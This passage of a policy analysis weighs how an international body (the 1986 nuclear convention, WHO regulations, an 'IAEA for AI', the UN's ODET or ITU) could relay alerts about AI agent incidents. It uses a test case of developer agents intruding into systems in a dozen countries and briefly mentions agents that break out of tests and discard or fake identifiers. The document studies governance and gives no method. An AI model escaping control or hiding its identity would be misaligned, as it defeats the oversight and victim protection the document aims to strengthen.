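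Much of this would transfer to AI with little change. Article 5 would have removed OpenAI's reason for waiting a month, because an initial notice can give a suspected cause. Article 3, the voluntary clause, suggests a way around the civilian and military problem that worried the Advisory Body. It covers accidents with nuclear weapons because Article 1 does not list them, and an AI convention could also make notification voluntary for military systems. The IAEA must relay any notice it receives, without verifying it first, and no government can pressure it to wait.

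If the state does not notify the IAEA, the agency has nothing to relay under Article 4. The convention has no clause on unofficial reports. IAEA officials could ask the government to confirm a rumour, but the convention would not oblige it to answer. An affected country could start a dispute under Article 11, which lets either side seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice if talks fail to settle the matter within a year. States can opt out of both arbitration and the court's jurisdiction.

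### The health duty

The International Health Regulations give the host much more to do. WHO must maintain a global early warning function, and states must verify events that WHO has heard about through unofficial sources.

Article 6 sets out the basic duty. Each state must assess health events on its territory using a decision instrument annexed to the regulations. Within 24 hours of that assessment, it must notify WHO of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

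The time limit starts at assessment rather than discovery, which is a weakness. Under a rule worded this way, OpenAI might have excused much of the time it spent investigating by saying it was still assessing. An AI rule should start the time limit at discovery, as Ortega's does. The health regulations partly cover the gap, because under Article 8 a state that lacks the information to finish its assessment should still keep WHO advised.

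Under Article 9, a country that finds evidence of a risk in another country, such as an imported case, must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. In the test case, this clause would bring in the thirteenth country.

WHO may also use reports from other sources, which could include newspapers or doctors. Articles 9 and 10 then set out a procedure:

1. WHO assesses the report, tells the government concerned about it and asks for verification. It may keep the source confidential only where it can justify doing so.
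2. Within 24 hours, the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and supply the information it has.
3. WHO offers to help assess the event.
4. If the government turns down the offer and the risk is big enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the government's views into account.

The Director-General of WHO can declare an emergency under Article 12 after consulting the state where the event is happening. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General consults a committee of outside experts, and the state cannot veto the declaration. Once an emergency is declared, WHO can issue recommendations on matters such as travel and trade, but states do not have to follow them.

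If a government stays silent about a health threat, the health regulations let WHO tell other countries without its agreement. This puts only limited pressure on governments to report. The regulations have no penalties, and complaints about poor compliance were common after Covid-19. Governments agreed in 2024 to set up an implementation committee, but its job is to help states and not to police them.

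The health regulations are worse than the nuclear convention at relaying warnings to other states. Article 11 stops WHO from making a state's own notification generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, such as WHO declaring an emergency or confirming international spread. This restriction encourages governments to be candid, which may justify the delay for a disease that takes days to incubate, but AI agents can move between countries in minutes. An AI instrument would do better to take its relay clause from the nuclear convention and its verification clauses from the health regulations.

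The time limits would also have to be shorter. If the host gave a government 24 hours to reply and then 48 hours to argue, three days of the test case could pass before it declared anything. The host would need to ask for verification within minutes and send an unconfirmed warning within an hour or so, whether or not anyone had replied.

Recent history suggests governments might resist this. In the negotiations that ended in 2024, they rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", a lower level of warning for events that fall short of an international emergency. Eleven states then rejected the amendments that did pass. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have objected mainly over sovereignty.

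Neither instrument works well for deciding which state should report an AI incident, either. A reactor accident happens in one country, and an outbreak usually starts in one. OpenAI is an American company, but its agents did their damage in Australia, so each government could reasonably have expected the other to file the report. Both states should have a duty to report, and whichever learns of the incident first should send the notice.

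### Companies hold the first information

Under both instruments, states give the notifications, and they can only report what they know. If an AI convention with the same terms as the nuclear one had been in force in August 2026, the United States would have had to warn Australia about the Medicare breach as soon as it found out. But nothing in the convention would have required OpenAI to tell the US government.

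A state that joined such a convention would need a domestic law like the one Ortega proposes, and its national agency would then have to notify the host. Each alert would therefore require two messages, either of which could be misdirected and go unread. A better treaty would require each state to make its developers notify the host and their own government at the same time. The company's legal obligation would still come from national law, because international organizations cannot normally impose duties on companies. The World Internet Conference also wants companies to be required to share risk information at several stages of developing and running a model.

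Under the rules on unofficial reports, WHO can act on information from people who have no duty to supply it, and an AI host could treat a developer's call the same way. A Secretariat office could publish a phone number and start taking calls without a treaty, provided that its instructions let it warn governments based on what a company tells it.

Companies would want confidentiality in return, and there are precedents for it. The IAEA Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work, and the 1957 agreement between the UN and the IAEA lets either organization withhold information if sharing it would betray the confidence of whoever supplied it. A host for AI alerts should protect a developer's code and security details, but it should not promise to keep secret that the developer's agents are inside a hospital's computer systems.

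### An "IAEA for AI"

Some people want to go much further and create an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield (2024) sets out a detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national rules for the largest AI models, promote research and share benefits. A separate agreement would keep advanced chips from countries whose rules the agency had not certified.

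Belfield argues mainly that the AI industry is concentrated and hard to hide. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, so governance can focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each sensitive nuclear good under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

This arrangement would help with alerts because a host that deals with ten companies can know the security staff at each one before anything goes wrong. Inspectors who already understood a developer's systems could also check a report far faster than inspectors new to them. The chips would give the agency some leverage over states that fail to report, which the IAEA lacks under the 1986 convention and WHO lacks under the health regulations. That leverage would be weakest against the United States, which runs many of the export controls the scheme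 would build on.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main criticisms of the comparison. Two of them, that AI has many uses and that it is difficult to detect, resemble the Advisory Body's doubts. The others are that private companies do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and the field changes quickly and unpredictably.

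Because AI has so many uses, a convention could not list the covered facilities as the nuclear one does, and would have to define incidents by their effects, as the health regulations do. A more serious problem is that AI incidents are harder to detect. Radiation that crosses a border can set off a neighbour's instruments, so a government cannot easily hide a large release, but an intrusion by AI agents may go unnoticed for weeks, as the Medicare breach did. An AI host would therefore depend even more than WHO does on unofficial reports, which the nuclear convention does not provide for.

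Politics would probably delay an agency more than technology would. Hatz describes work on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal in the 1940s to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could see a chip agreement that began with the United States and its allies in much the same way. Other research in the review found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Inspections of AI developers would immediately face the same problem, though a message that agents are loose in twelve countries would reveal much less than an inspection.

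Belfield accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades, and proposes starting with tests of new models and ending with trial inspections of data centres. If governments tie alerts to that timetable, a country whose hospital network is under attack will have to wait for states to agree on chips before it receives an alert.

Hatz argues that nuclear comparisons can be instructive even where the nuclear policy would fail for AI. For alerts, the lesson is to borrow first from the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and consider the 1956 IAEA Statute later.

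### Forms and powers

The table assumes that no AI convention exists and that the Security Council has not acted. For the two treaty-based forms, it lists what a new treaty could provide and an existing example where there is one.

| Power | Secretariat office | Subsidiary organ of the Assembly | Specialized agency | Related organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept voluntary notices, including from companies | Yes, if the Secretary-General or the Assembly approves | Yes, if its resolution allows | Yes, if its treaty allows | Yes, if its treaty allows |
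| Warn governments before verification | Yes, under its instructions | Yes, if its resolution allows | Possible; WHO must first seek verification of unofficial reports | Possible; the IAEA relays state notices at once |
| Oblige states to notify | No | No | Yes, through its treaty or regulations | Yes, through its own treaty or a separate one |
| Require a silent state to answer | No, it can only ask | No, it can only ask | Possible; WHO can ask for a reply within 24 hours | Possible; the 1986 convention gives the IAEA no such right |
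| Declare an emergency against a state's wishes | Only as its own opinion | Only as advice | Possible; WHO can, but its recommendations are not binding | Possible; the 1986 convention has no such power |
| Oblige a company to report | No | No | Only through national law | Only through national law |

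## Could the Secretary-General's technology office run the alerts?

Hosting the alerts in a Secretariat office would not require a treaty, and the Secretariat already has an office that works on AI, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Its head reports to the Secretary-General, and its staff deal with both governments and technology companies. But it has about seven posts on the UN's regular budget, barely enough to staff one desk around the clock.

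### From envoy to office

ODET began as the office of a single envoy. Guterres first said in 2018 that he intended to appoint an envoy on technology and filled the post in 2021, according to *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), by the General Assembly's Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked for an office to take over the envoy's work, and the Assembly approved one from the start of 2025. Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, now heads it as an Under-Secretary-General, one of the UN's most senior ranks.

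UN ODET's *Who we are* lists five tasks, which match those the Secretariat described to the budget committee:

- advise the UN's leaders on trends in technology
- act as the UN's advocate and focal point for digital cooperation, including with companies
- bring governments and others together to discuss policy
- coordinate the UN's own work on digital technology
- support the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact

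None of these tasks involves urgent messages. The second comes closest, because an office meant to talk to technology companies can hardly refuse a call from one. But warning a dozen governments about what the company said would go beyond that task. The Secretariat told the committee that ODET would focus on "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight", meaning it helps other organisations work together but has no authority over them.

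The Secretary-General or the Assembly could add alerts to the list, and an obvious time would be 2027, when governments review the Compact. During consultations on the office, member states asked for a mandate that could keep up with a fast-changing field.

### What ODET does now

Much of ODET's work is supporting other people's meetings and reports. Its largest AI task is probably the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Gill and ODET coordinate a team that includes people from ITU and UNESCO. The team handles logistics and administration and gives other help when the Panel asks, but it doesn't direct the Panel's scientific work.

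The UN General Assembly gave the Secretariat no new money to support the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the Secretary-General to do this "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on staff from across the UN. It also encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate, and requires that their contributions be public. An alerting function set up on the same terms would have a mandate but no staff on duty overnight.

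ODET also runs events, including *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, an all-day conference it held in New York on 21 September 2026, the day the Panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach. The press release for the brief listed two ODET staff as media contacts. Staff who work on meetings and publications can learn to handle emergencies, but other people would have to take over the meetings.

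### Posts, money and expertise

The Secretary-General originally wanted a larger office. For 2025 he asked the Assembly for sixteen posts, six of which already existed and were funded by donations. The budget committee advised against all ten new posts. It wanted the UN to map its existing coordination groups first, to avoid duplication, and then build up the office in phases. Governments took that advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

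The later figures come from the UN Secretary-General's *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) and the General Assembly's December budget resolution, *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

| Stage | Regular-budget posts | Regular budget |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed for 2025 | 16 | $2.69 million |
| Approved for 2025 | 6 | $1.62 million |
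| First proposal for 2026 | 9 | $1.90 million |
| Revised proposal for 2026 | 8 | $1.61 million |
| After the Assembly's decision for 2026 | 7 at most | Unclear |

The last row is an inference. The Assembly refused one junior programme officer post, which leaves at most seven of the eight posts Guterres requested.

Donors and governments pay for some of the office's staff, so it has more people than posts. A staff list from November 2024, when it was still the envoy's office, shows eleven positions, two of them vacant. Three of the eleven belonged to Junior Professional Officers, whom governments usually sponsor. It is unclear how many people ODET has in 2026 and how many of them depend on donations.

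Donors gave the envoy's office about $5.3 million between January 2021 and November 2024. More than 60% of that came from the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that funds work on AI and data. Neither the United States nor China is on the list of donors. Donations suit a research project or a conference, which can wait for the next grant, but an alert desk has to stay staffed between grants. A desk that took money from AI developers would also have trouble convincing anyone that it treated them all alike.

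The UN doesn't appear to publish how many ODET staff have technical backgrounds in AI. The 2024 list gives job titles and nationalities but not qualifications. Apart from Gill, everyone on it was a programme manager, an administrator or a junior expert. Some of them may know a lot about AI, but none of their titles suggests they could read a developer's logs at short notice.

ODET also could not easily hire someone to do this work. Its 2025 budget included $105,900 for consultants, and the revised proposal for 2026 cut that to zero. Its budget for phones, internet access and copying was $3,700 for the year.

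Expertise elsewhere in the UN is scattered. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions received a list of a dozen organisations that work on digital cooperation, most of them outside the Secretariat. Those inside it, including the departments for economic affairs, disarmament, trade and human rights, study how AI affects their own fields. That work is useful for a report on jobs or weapons, but not for finding out what an AI agent has copied from a hospital.

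The Secretariat's technology office, a separate department that runs the UN's own computers, may have more suitable people, since it presumably handles intrusions itself. But the Secretariat told the committee that this office serves only the UN. Lending its engineers to an alerting desk would require at least a new instruction and would leave fewer people protecting the UN's own systems. The UN also has an inter-agency working group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO run with voluntary funding. ODET could find experts through it on a weekday, but there is no sign that any of its members are on call.

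In 2021, ODET's predecessor helped survey more than 40 UN organisations about their digital work and collected over 500 entries. These entries are a decent starting point for a contact list.

### The cash shortage

ODET would be asking for staff at a bad time. In March 2025 Guterres launched UN80, a reform programme meant to make the UN cheaper and more effective. His revised budget for 2026 proposed cutting the Secretariat's resources by 15.1% and its posts by 18.8% from 2025 levels. Governments largely agreed, and in December 2025 they adopted a $3.45 billion budget that abolished 2,900 positions, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that by October 2026, 3,116 posts had been cut and Guterres was proposing to cut another $40.8 million in 2027.

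ODET fared better than most in these cuts. The revision cut its first proposal for 2026 by 15.1%, but that left its budget only 0.7% below the 2025 level, and it probably gained a post while the Secretariat as a whole lost almost a fifth of its posts. It paid for this by spending less on travel, consultants and contractors. It also planned to abolish its administrative assistant's post and share the work among the remaining staff.

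In addition to the budget cuts, some governments pay late. In autumn 2025 the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from a reserve to meet its September payroll and then had to borrow twice more, according to the commentary *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). Unpaid contributions to the regular budget stood at $1.46 billion in October 2026, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). An Indian diplomat complained that a single member state owed more than 90% of it, referring to the United States without naming it. The United States had paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September.

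In June 2026 the Assembly ended a rule under which the UN had to return unspent money to governments that had never paid it in, as Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) explains. The change gives the UN some relief, but it doesn't make governments pay on time.

The revised budget set aside $1.49 million for eight ODET posts, or a little under $190,000 each. At that rate, a desk with five duty officers would cost about $930,000 a year. The UN as a whole could afford this, since it is less than 0.03% of the regular budget, but it is more than half of what ODET has.

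Whether ODET could get the extra money depends on how strictly governments apply their budget policy. In the 2026 budget resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to absorb the cost of new mandates within existing resources "where appropriate". It also based the budget on the assumption that 10.3% of professional posts would be vacant. Most offices can function with a tenth of their posts vacant, but a five-person duty desk with one vacancy cannot cover every night. If governments want ODET to run the alerts, they should exempt the duty posts from hiring freezes and budget for six or seven people.

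A desk spread across time zones could be cheaper to run, or at least easier to staff. ODET already works from New York, Geneva and Valencia. The Secretariat also has an office in Bangkok, where 02:00 UTC is nine in the morning. Duty officers in New York, Europe and Bangkok could cover the whole day without anyone working through the night, although they would still need to share the weekends. This would also fit UN80, under which the Secretariat is moving some work to cheaper cities.

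### Is a direct line to the Secretary-General enough?

The best argument for ODET is that it belongs to no single agency, so it isn't tied to one kind of ministry. When the budget committee asked what the new office would add, the Secretariat answered that no existing entity had a cross-sector mandate. It described ODET as an "honest broker" among UN organisations and a first point of contact for smaller delegations.

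ODET's relationships with governments matter for inclusion, because a diplomat from a small country with no AI agency may well know someone there. But these relationships are mostly with diplomats and policy officials, who are the wrong people to call in an emergency, such as when AI agents have broken into a power company's systems. ODET would still have to find a technical contact point in each of 193 countries, which would take months. It could start now with its current staff, and the list would be useful even if governments later chose another host.

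Gill's access to the Secretary-General is harder to value. In a crisis, he could get a decision from the Secretary-General much faster than an official three levels down could, and the Secretary-General can phone a president or, under Article 99 of the Charter, bring the matter to the Security Council. None of this is necessary for a first alert, which should go out under standing instructions without senior approval. Duty officers would be slower to issue warnings if they had to consult the Secretary-General before each one.

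Running the alerts from this office could also expose them to political pressure. Suppose an alert concerns an American developer and the US government wants it delayed for a few days. The duty officer's boss reports to someone whose payroll depends on money that the United States owes. The Charter bars UN staff from taking instructions from governments, but that is little help if an official worried about next month's cash delays the alert without being told to.

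The personal connection will soon change, when Guterres leaves office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical moment for global AI governance. The next Secretary-General might keep Gill, appoint a different envoy or give priority to other issues. ODET itself is safer because the General Assembly approved it.

Some critics do not want ODET to be permanent. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Governance Needs the IGF* (the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN meeting on internet policy), written while the office was still a proposal, asks why it should continue once the Compact has been carried out. The Secretary-General's position was that ODET's work on emerging technologies is a continuing function and "would continue to evolve based on decisions of the Assembly". For alerts, the Secretary-General's position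 is stronger, because a warning system would be of little use if it closed once the Compact had been carried out. The critics' worry about duplication is more serious, since the United States and China both pressed for less of it in the 2026 budget talks. ODET's supporters would have to show that no other UN office could do the job for less.

ODET cannot demand information from companies, but no other UN office can either. Its lack of a duty desk and technical staff is a stronger reason not to host the alerts there, since another part of the UN may already have both.

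### ODET in the test case

Suppose that nothing changes before the developer discovers its agents at 02:00 UTC on a Sunday.

At hour 1, ODET's offices are closed, and its public description of its work does not include a duty desk. If somebody at the company has Gill's mobile number, he might answer, understand the problem and call the Secretary-General's office that night. Otherwise, the company will probably send an email, as OpenAI did to Australia.

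Even in the lucky case, Gill has no standing authority to send an unverified warning and would want permission first. He then has to reach twelve governments. He can try their missions to the UN, where a duty diplomat may answer the phone and start looking for someone at home with technical expertise. That search could take most of Sunday for a country with no AI agency.

Hour 24 is still Sunday evening in New York. Unless someone called a private phone, staff in Geneva and Valencia would see the message at around hour 30 and those in New York at about hour 36, which is how long OpenAI's email sat unread at Services Australia. If Gill did get a call, a few people could have spent Sunday chasing acknowledgements and might know roughly which governments had replied. The office would have no one to examine the logs and no budget to hire anyone. It could ask ITU or a national AI institute for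 help, but the developer would not have to show either of them anything. The office would probably learn of a thirteenth country only if the developer found it or the country itself called.

If ODET had five duty officers, a contact list and written permission to send unconfirmed warnings, the developer would reach a person within minutes, and the first alert could go out within the hour. The technical gap would remain unless ODET also had engineers on call from outside the UN.

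By day 7, ODET is doing work that suits it. An Under-Secretary-General can invite thirteen governments and a chief executive to the same video call and expect most of them to come. The office can ask UN agencies to help countries that can't repair their own systems, and it knows roughly which agency does what. It has no emergency fund for this, so the agencies would have to find the money or ask donors for it.

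Meanwhile, most of ODET's staff would have set aside all other work for a week, including their work for the Panel. If a second incident began that night, the same people would have to respond to it.

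## Could the International Telecommunication Union run the alerts?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works with nearly every government and has far more people working on AI than ODET. It also helps countries deliver warnings about storms and floods. But its members have confined its AI work to telecommunications. They normally revise its mandate only every four years, and their latest chance to do so was in Doha in November 2026.

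### How ITU works

European governments founded ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph systems. It now coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards and helps poorer countries build networks. Its founding treaties are a constitution and a convention.

The Plenipotentiary Conference, where each member state has one vote, makes ITU's main decisions. It adopts ITU's strategy and budget, elects its leaders and can amend both treaties, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The Internet Society is a non-profit that supports open internet standards and is a non-voting member of ITU.

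Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states controls spending and oversees how the staff carry out policy. Fiona Alexander, a former US internet governance official, considers it one of ITU's two most powerful governing bodies. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the United States and China both won Council seats in Doha. Delegates also re-elected ITU's American Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who ran unopposed.

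ITU also admits companies, universities and technical bodies, over 1,000 of them by its own count (eTrade for all, *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*). They work with government engineers on technical standards but cannot vote. An AI developer that joined would have a formal relationship with ITU before an incident occurred. However, the people a company sends to standards meetings are rarely the ones who handle security incidents, so ITU would need a separate list of emergency contacts.

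ITU's finances look healthier than the Secretariat's. Alexander credits Bogdan-Martin with achieving a budget surplus through tighter spending and cheaper translation. Even so, she asked the Council for more money for ITU's existing AI work, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). An alerting desk would have to compete with that request for funding.

### A mandate every four years

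A government that wants ITU to do something new usually proposes a resolution to the Plenipotentiary Conference. This can be quick if a conference is near. On 9 August 2022, CEPT, the group of European postal and telecommunications authorities, submitted a draft resolution on AI, *Artificial intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). Canada and the United States submitted their own draft, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), on 5 September. A working group had a common text by 6 October, the date of ITU's *Draft new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The conference adopted the final version as Resolution 214 before it closed on 14 October, less than ten weeks after the European draft.

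The main obstacle to ITU running the alerts is the wait between its conferences. Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach on 24 September 2026, 25 days before the 19 October deadline for proposals to the Doha conference. A government that wanted ITU to respond had only that time to work out a proposal and find allies. ITU can accept late proposals, but the next regular conference is not due until 2030.

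The Council can act sooner because it meets every year. Russia pointed out in a 2026 proposal to the Council that members can update a Council resolution annually, which allows "a prompt response to emerging problems". In 2027, for example, the Council could ask the staff to test an alerting service with volunteer countries. But the Council acts within powers that the Plenipotentiary delegates to it, so a member that disliked the trial could argue that the Council had exceeded them.

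Obliging states to notify ITU of AI incidents would take longer still, because it would need a new treaty or a change to an existing one. In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States asked delegates in Doha to leave the main existing treaties, ITU's constitution and convention, entirely unchanged.

### The warnings ITU already helps to carry

ITU is one of the main partners in Early Warnings for All, a UN initiative that aims to protect everyone on Earth with timely disaster alerts by 2027. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) leads on forecasting, and ITU leads on getting the warnings to people. ITU also leads the initiative's subgroup on AI, according to ITU's *New UN initiative to reduce disaster risk with AI*. One of its tools is a map that uses AI to find places where people live beyond the reach of mobile alerts. The map has produced results for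 33 countries.

ITU's work on public warnings aims to reach millions of people at once. An alert about AI agents would go first to perhaps a few hundred officials, most of whom have good internet connections. ITU's experience of dealing with governments in poorer countries would be useful, but its coverage maps would matter only if a government later had to warn the public.

The Tampere Convention deals with the aftermath of a disaster. Governments adopted it in 1998, partly because customs officers and licensing rules kept stopping relief teams from using their radios and satellite phones. It came into force in 2005, and roughly 50 states have joined. A state can ask other parties for telecommunications help, and the parties agree to reduce customs and licensing barriers where possible. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator runs the arrangement with technical support from ITU.

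The convention's definition of a disaster includes serious disruption caused by an accident or human activity. If AI agents brought down a country's phone network, its government could use the convention to bring in satellite equipment. But no clause requires anyone to report an incident to ITU, so the government could not rely on the convention to find out that AI agents were involved.

ITU's constitution also requires international telecommunications services to give absolute priority to messages concerning safety of life, and to urgent messages from the World Health Organization about epidemics. Governments could add AI alerts to this provision, but it would make little practical difference. OpenAI's email to Australia went unnoticed because nobody was watching the mailbox, not because the network was busy.

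ITU's most useful contribution may be the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a message format that divides a warning into standard fields so that computers, phone networks and broadcasters can all process the same message. The standards group OASIS developed CAP, and ITU adopted it as a recommendation in 2007. Countries use it mainly for weather and other natural hazards, but it also has categories for security and infrastructure.

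The table shows the main fields and how a host might fill them in for the test case, about an hour after the developer found its agents in a dozen countries.

| Field | What it contains | First AI alert |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, sender, time sent | A unique reference, the issuing body and the time | The host's reference and address, 03:00 UTC |
| Status | Actual, exercise, system, test or draft | Actual |
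| Message type | Alert, update, cancellation, acknowledgement or error | Alert |
| Scope | Public, restricted or private | Private, with the contact points' addresses |
| Category | One or more of twelve types | Security, infrastructure |
| Event | A short description | AI agents active in computer systems without permission |
| Urgency | Immediate, expected, future, past or unknown | Immediate |
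| Severity | Extreme, severe, moderate, minor or unknown | Unknown |
| Certainty | Observed, likely, possible, unlikely or unknown | Likely |
| Response type | A standard action, such as evacuate, monitor or assess | Assess |
| Instruction | What recipients should do | Search logs for the listed addresses, keep copies, call the host |
| Area | Place names, map shapes or codes | The twelve countries' names and codes |
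| Resource | A link or attached file | The developer's list of technical traces |
| Expiry | When the information lapses | 09:00 UTC, unless the host updates it |

Several of these features suit an alerting function. The contact points can return acknowledgements in the same format, so the duty officer can see which countries have not replied. An update refers to the message it corrects, which makes it easier to send an unconfirmed warning first and fix it later. One message can contain the same information in several languages. The sender can also sign it digitally, which is important because an attacker could send a forged alert telling twelve governments to disconnect their hospitals.

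Other fields fit less well. CAP defines severity by the threat to life or property, which is hard to apply to stolen records. A map shape doesn't help when the agents could reach any computer on the internet. CAP also has no standard field for the developer whose agents are involved, or for whether the host has verified the report. The host could put both in the description at first. ITU and OASIS could later agree on a standard way to add them, probably without waiting for a Plenipotentiary Conference.

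An ITU study group is developing security standards for AI agents, including ways to manage their identities. With a reliable identifier, Hugging Face might have known whose agents were in its systems instead of guessing. This would work only if developers adopted the standard and agents that had broken out of a test could not discard or fake the identifier.

### Who fills in the certainty field?

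Forecasters judge whether a cyclone is likely and how severe it could be, and phone companies and broadcasters pass on the warning. ITU is not expected to verify the threat. WMO keeps a register of the bodies in each country that may issue official alerts, so that recipients know whose warnings to trust.

AI has no equivalent of the national forecaster. CAP lists the options for the certainty field, such as "possible" and "likely", but does not help the duty officer choose between them. To choose, someone has to question the developer, look at the logs and compare them with what the victims can see.

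ITU has staff who know about AI. Its 2026 report identifies more than 40 "active AI curators" across the organisation, while ODET has about seven posts in total. The report connects the curators with AI for Good, a programme of conferences, courses and competitions. It also describes more than 470 AI standards and related publications that ITU and its members have issued or are developing, but it does not describe anyone who investigates incidents. Some of the curators could probably read an agent's logs, but ITU would have to identify them and arrange for them to be on call.

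### ITU-IMPACT, the cyber threat centre in Malaysia

ITU has previously tried to do more than carry warnings. In 2008 it signed an agreement with the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), which the Malaysian government had started with a $13 million grant. IMPACT opened its headquarters in Cyberjaya, near Kuala Lumpur, the following year. In 2011 it formally became the body that carried out ITU's cybersecurity work.

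IMPACT's Global Response Centre collected threat information from security companies and passed it to member countries. A second system let experts in different countries consult one another securely. IMPACT also trained officials, assessed whether countries were ready to create national computer emergency teams, and ran exercises for them.

More than 140 countries joined. Many had little cyber defence of their own, so they had an obvious reason to accept free information and training. The United States stayed out, but American companies took part, and Symantec shared threat reports. This is mildly encouraging for a UN agency hosting AI alerts, because it suggests that developers might report to it even if their government will not.

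In spring 2012, after malicious software had wiped computers in Iran, ITU asked the Russian security company Kaspersky to look for the cause. Kaspersky instead found Flame, spying software that had probably been operating for at least two years. ITU prepared a warning for its member states, and its cybersecurity coordinator called it the most serious the agency had ever issued. Within weeks, *The Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

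The Flame case shows that ITU can warn governments about a technical threat without a treaty that requires anyone to report it. But ITU depended on Kaspersky to assess the threat, and an American official could reasonably have questioned a UN warning based on a Russian company's findings. An AI host would face similar suspicion if it asked one developer to examine another's agents, so it should have experts from several countries on call.

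IMPACT seems to have dropped out of ITU's cybersecurity programme by the late 2010s, and neither ITU nor Malaysia appears to have published a full explanation. ITU still helps countries set up national computer emergency teams and runs exercises for them. The threat centre was probably more fragile because, despite its many members, it relied heavily on one government for its building and initial money.

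### Resolution 214 and the Doha conference

In 2022, ITU's members adopted a cautious resolution on AI, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*. Under it, ITU may continue work on AI related to telecommunications "within its mandate and core competencies", especially studies, information-sharing and training that help networks run more efficiently. ITU should also encourage the networks that AI needs and work with other UN agencies on uses of AI for development.

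The AI resolution does not mention incidents, emergencies or unsafe AI systems. Its closest provision to an alerting function is an instruction to share information and advice about using AI in telecommunications, including the "opportunities and challenges". A broad reading of that instruction could include warnings about AI agents inside a phone company, but it would be much harder to include agents inside a hospital or a statistics portal. ITU's separate resolution on cybersecurity, Resolution 130, might be a better basis for AI alerts because it covers confidence and security in digital technology generally.

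ITU's leaders have taken a broader view of their role. According to ITU, they told the Council in 2026 that the 2022 conference had "sharpened our focus on AI governance", although the word "governance" does not appear in Resolution 214. The Council had also called for ITU to expand its AI activities further, ITU reported. Any government that wanted to keep the UN out of AI governance could see that ITU was moving towards it.

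By the time delegates met in Doha, the United States wanted to narrow a resolution it had helped to start. Its proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. This account comes from *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an article on the internet policy website CircleID. ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) shows that the proposal, Addendum 10 to the American submission, went online on 25 October, fifteen days before the conference opened. The proposal was consistent with the United States' general position, which is that it will reject any UN attempt to control AI.

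Changing the term could by itself have caused trouble for an alerting function. Governments have no agreed definition of superintelligence, and a duty officer should not have to decide whether an agent is superintelligent before warning a hospital. The ban on governance work might still have left room for alerts, since passing on a message is different from regulating the company that sent it. But officials worried about breaking the ban could have cited it to justify not sending alerts.

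Five other proposals concerned the same resolution, from the African Telecommunications Union, CEPT, the Arab states, Australia, and a group of China, India and Viet Nam. CircleID calls all five modest. Australia had more reason than anyone to ask for an alerting function because it had learned about the Medicare breach only weeks earlier, but a proposal described as modest probably did not include one.

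The conference closed on 27 November. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions. Governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability, build technical expertise in developing countries, and improve communications for disaster response. ITU posted a provisional version of the Final Acts on the closing day but restricted it to authorised users, so the public cannot yet see the wording of Resolution 214 or whether any of the American restrictions survived.

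The announced priorities suggest that ITU will continue to work on AI, but they do not include receiving or checking reports of AI incidents. Even if the American text failed completely, ITU would probably need a new decision before it could run a full alerting function.

### The older dispute over ITU's remit

Governments were arguing about how broad ITU's remit should be long before they argued about AI. In December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border services. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new version, 89 signed at the conference. The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and most other European countries were among those that refused.

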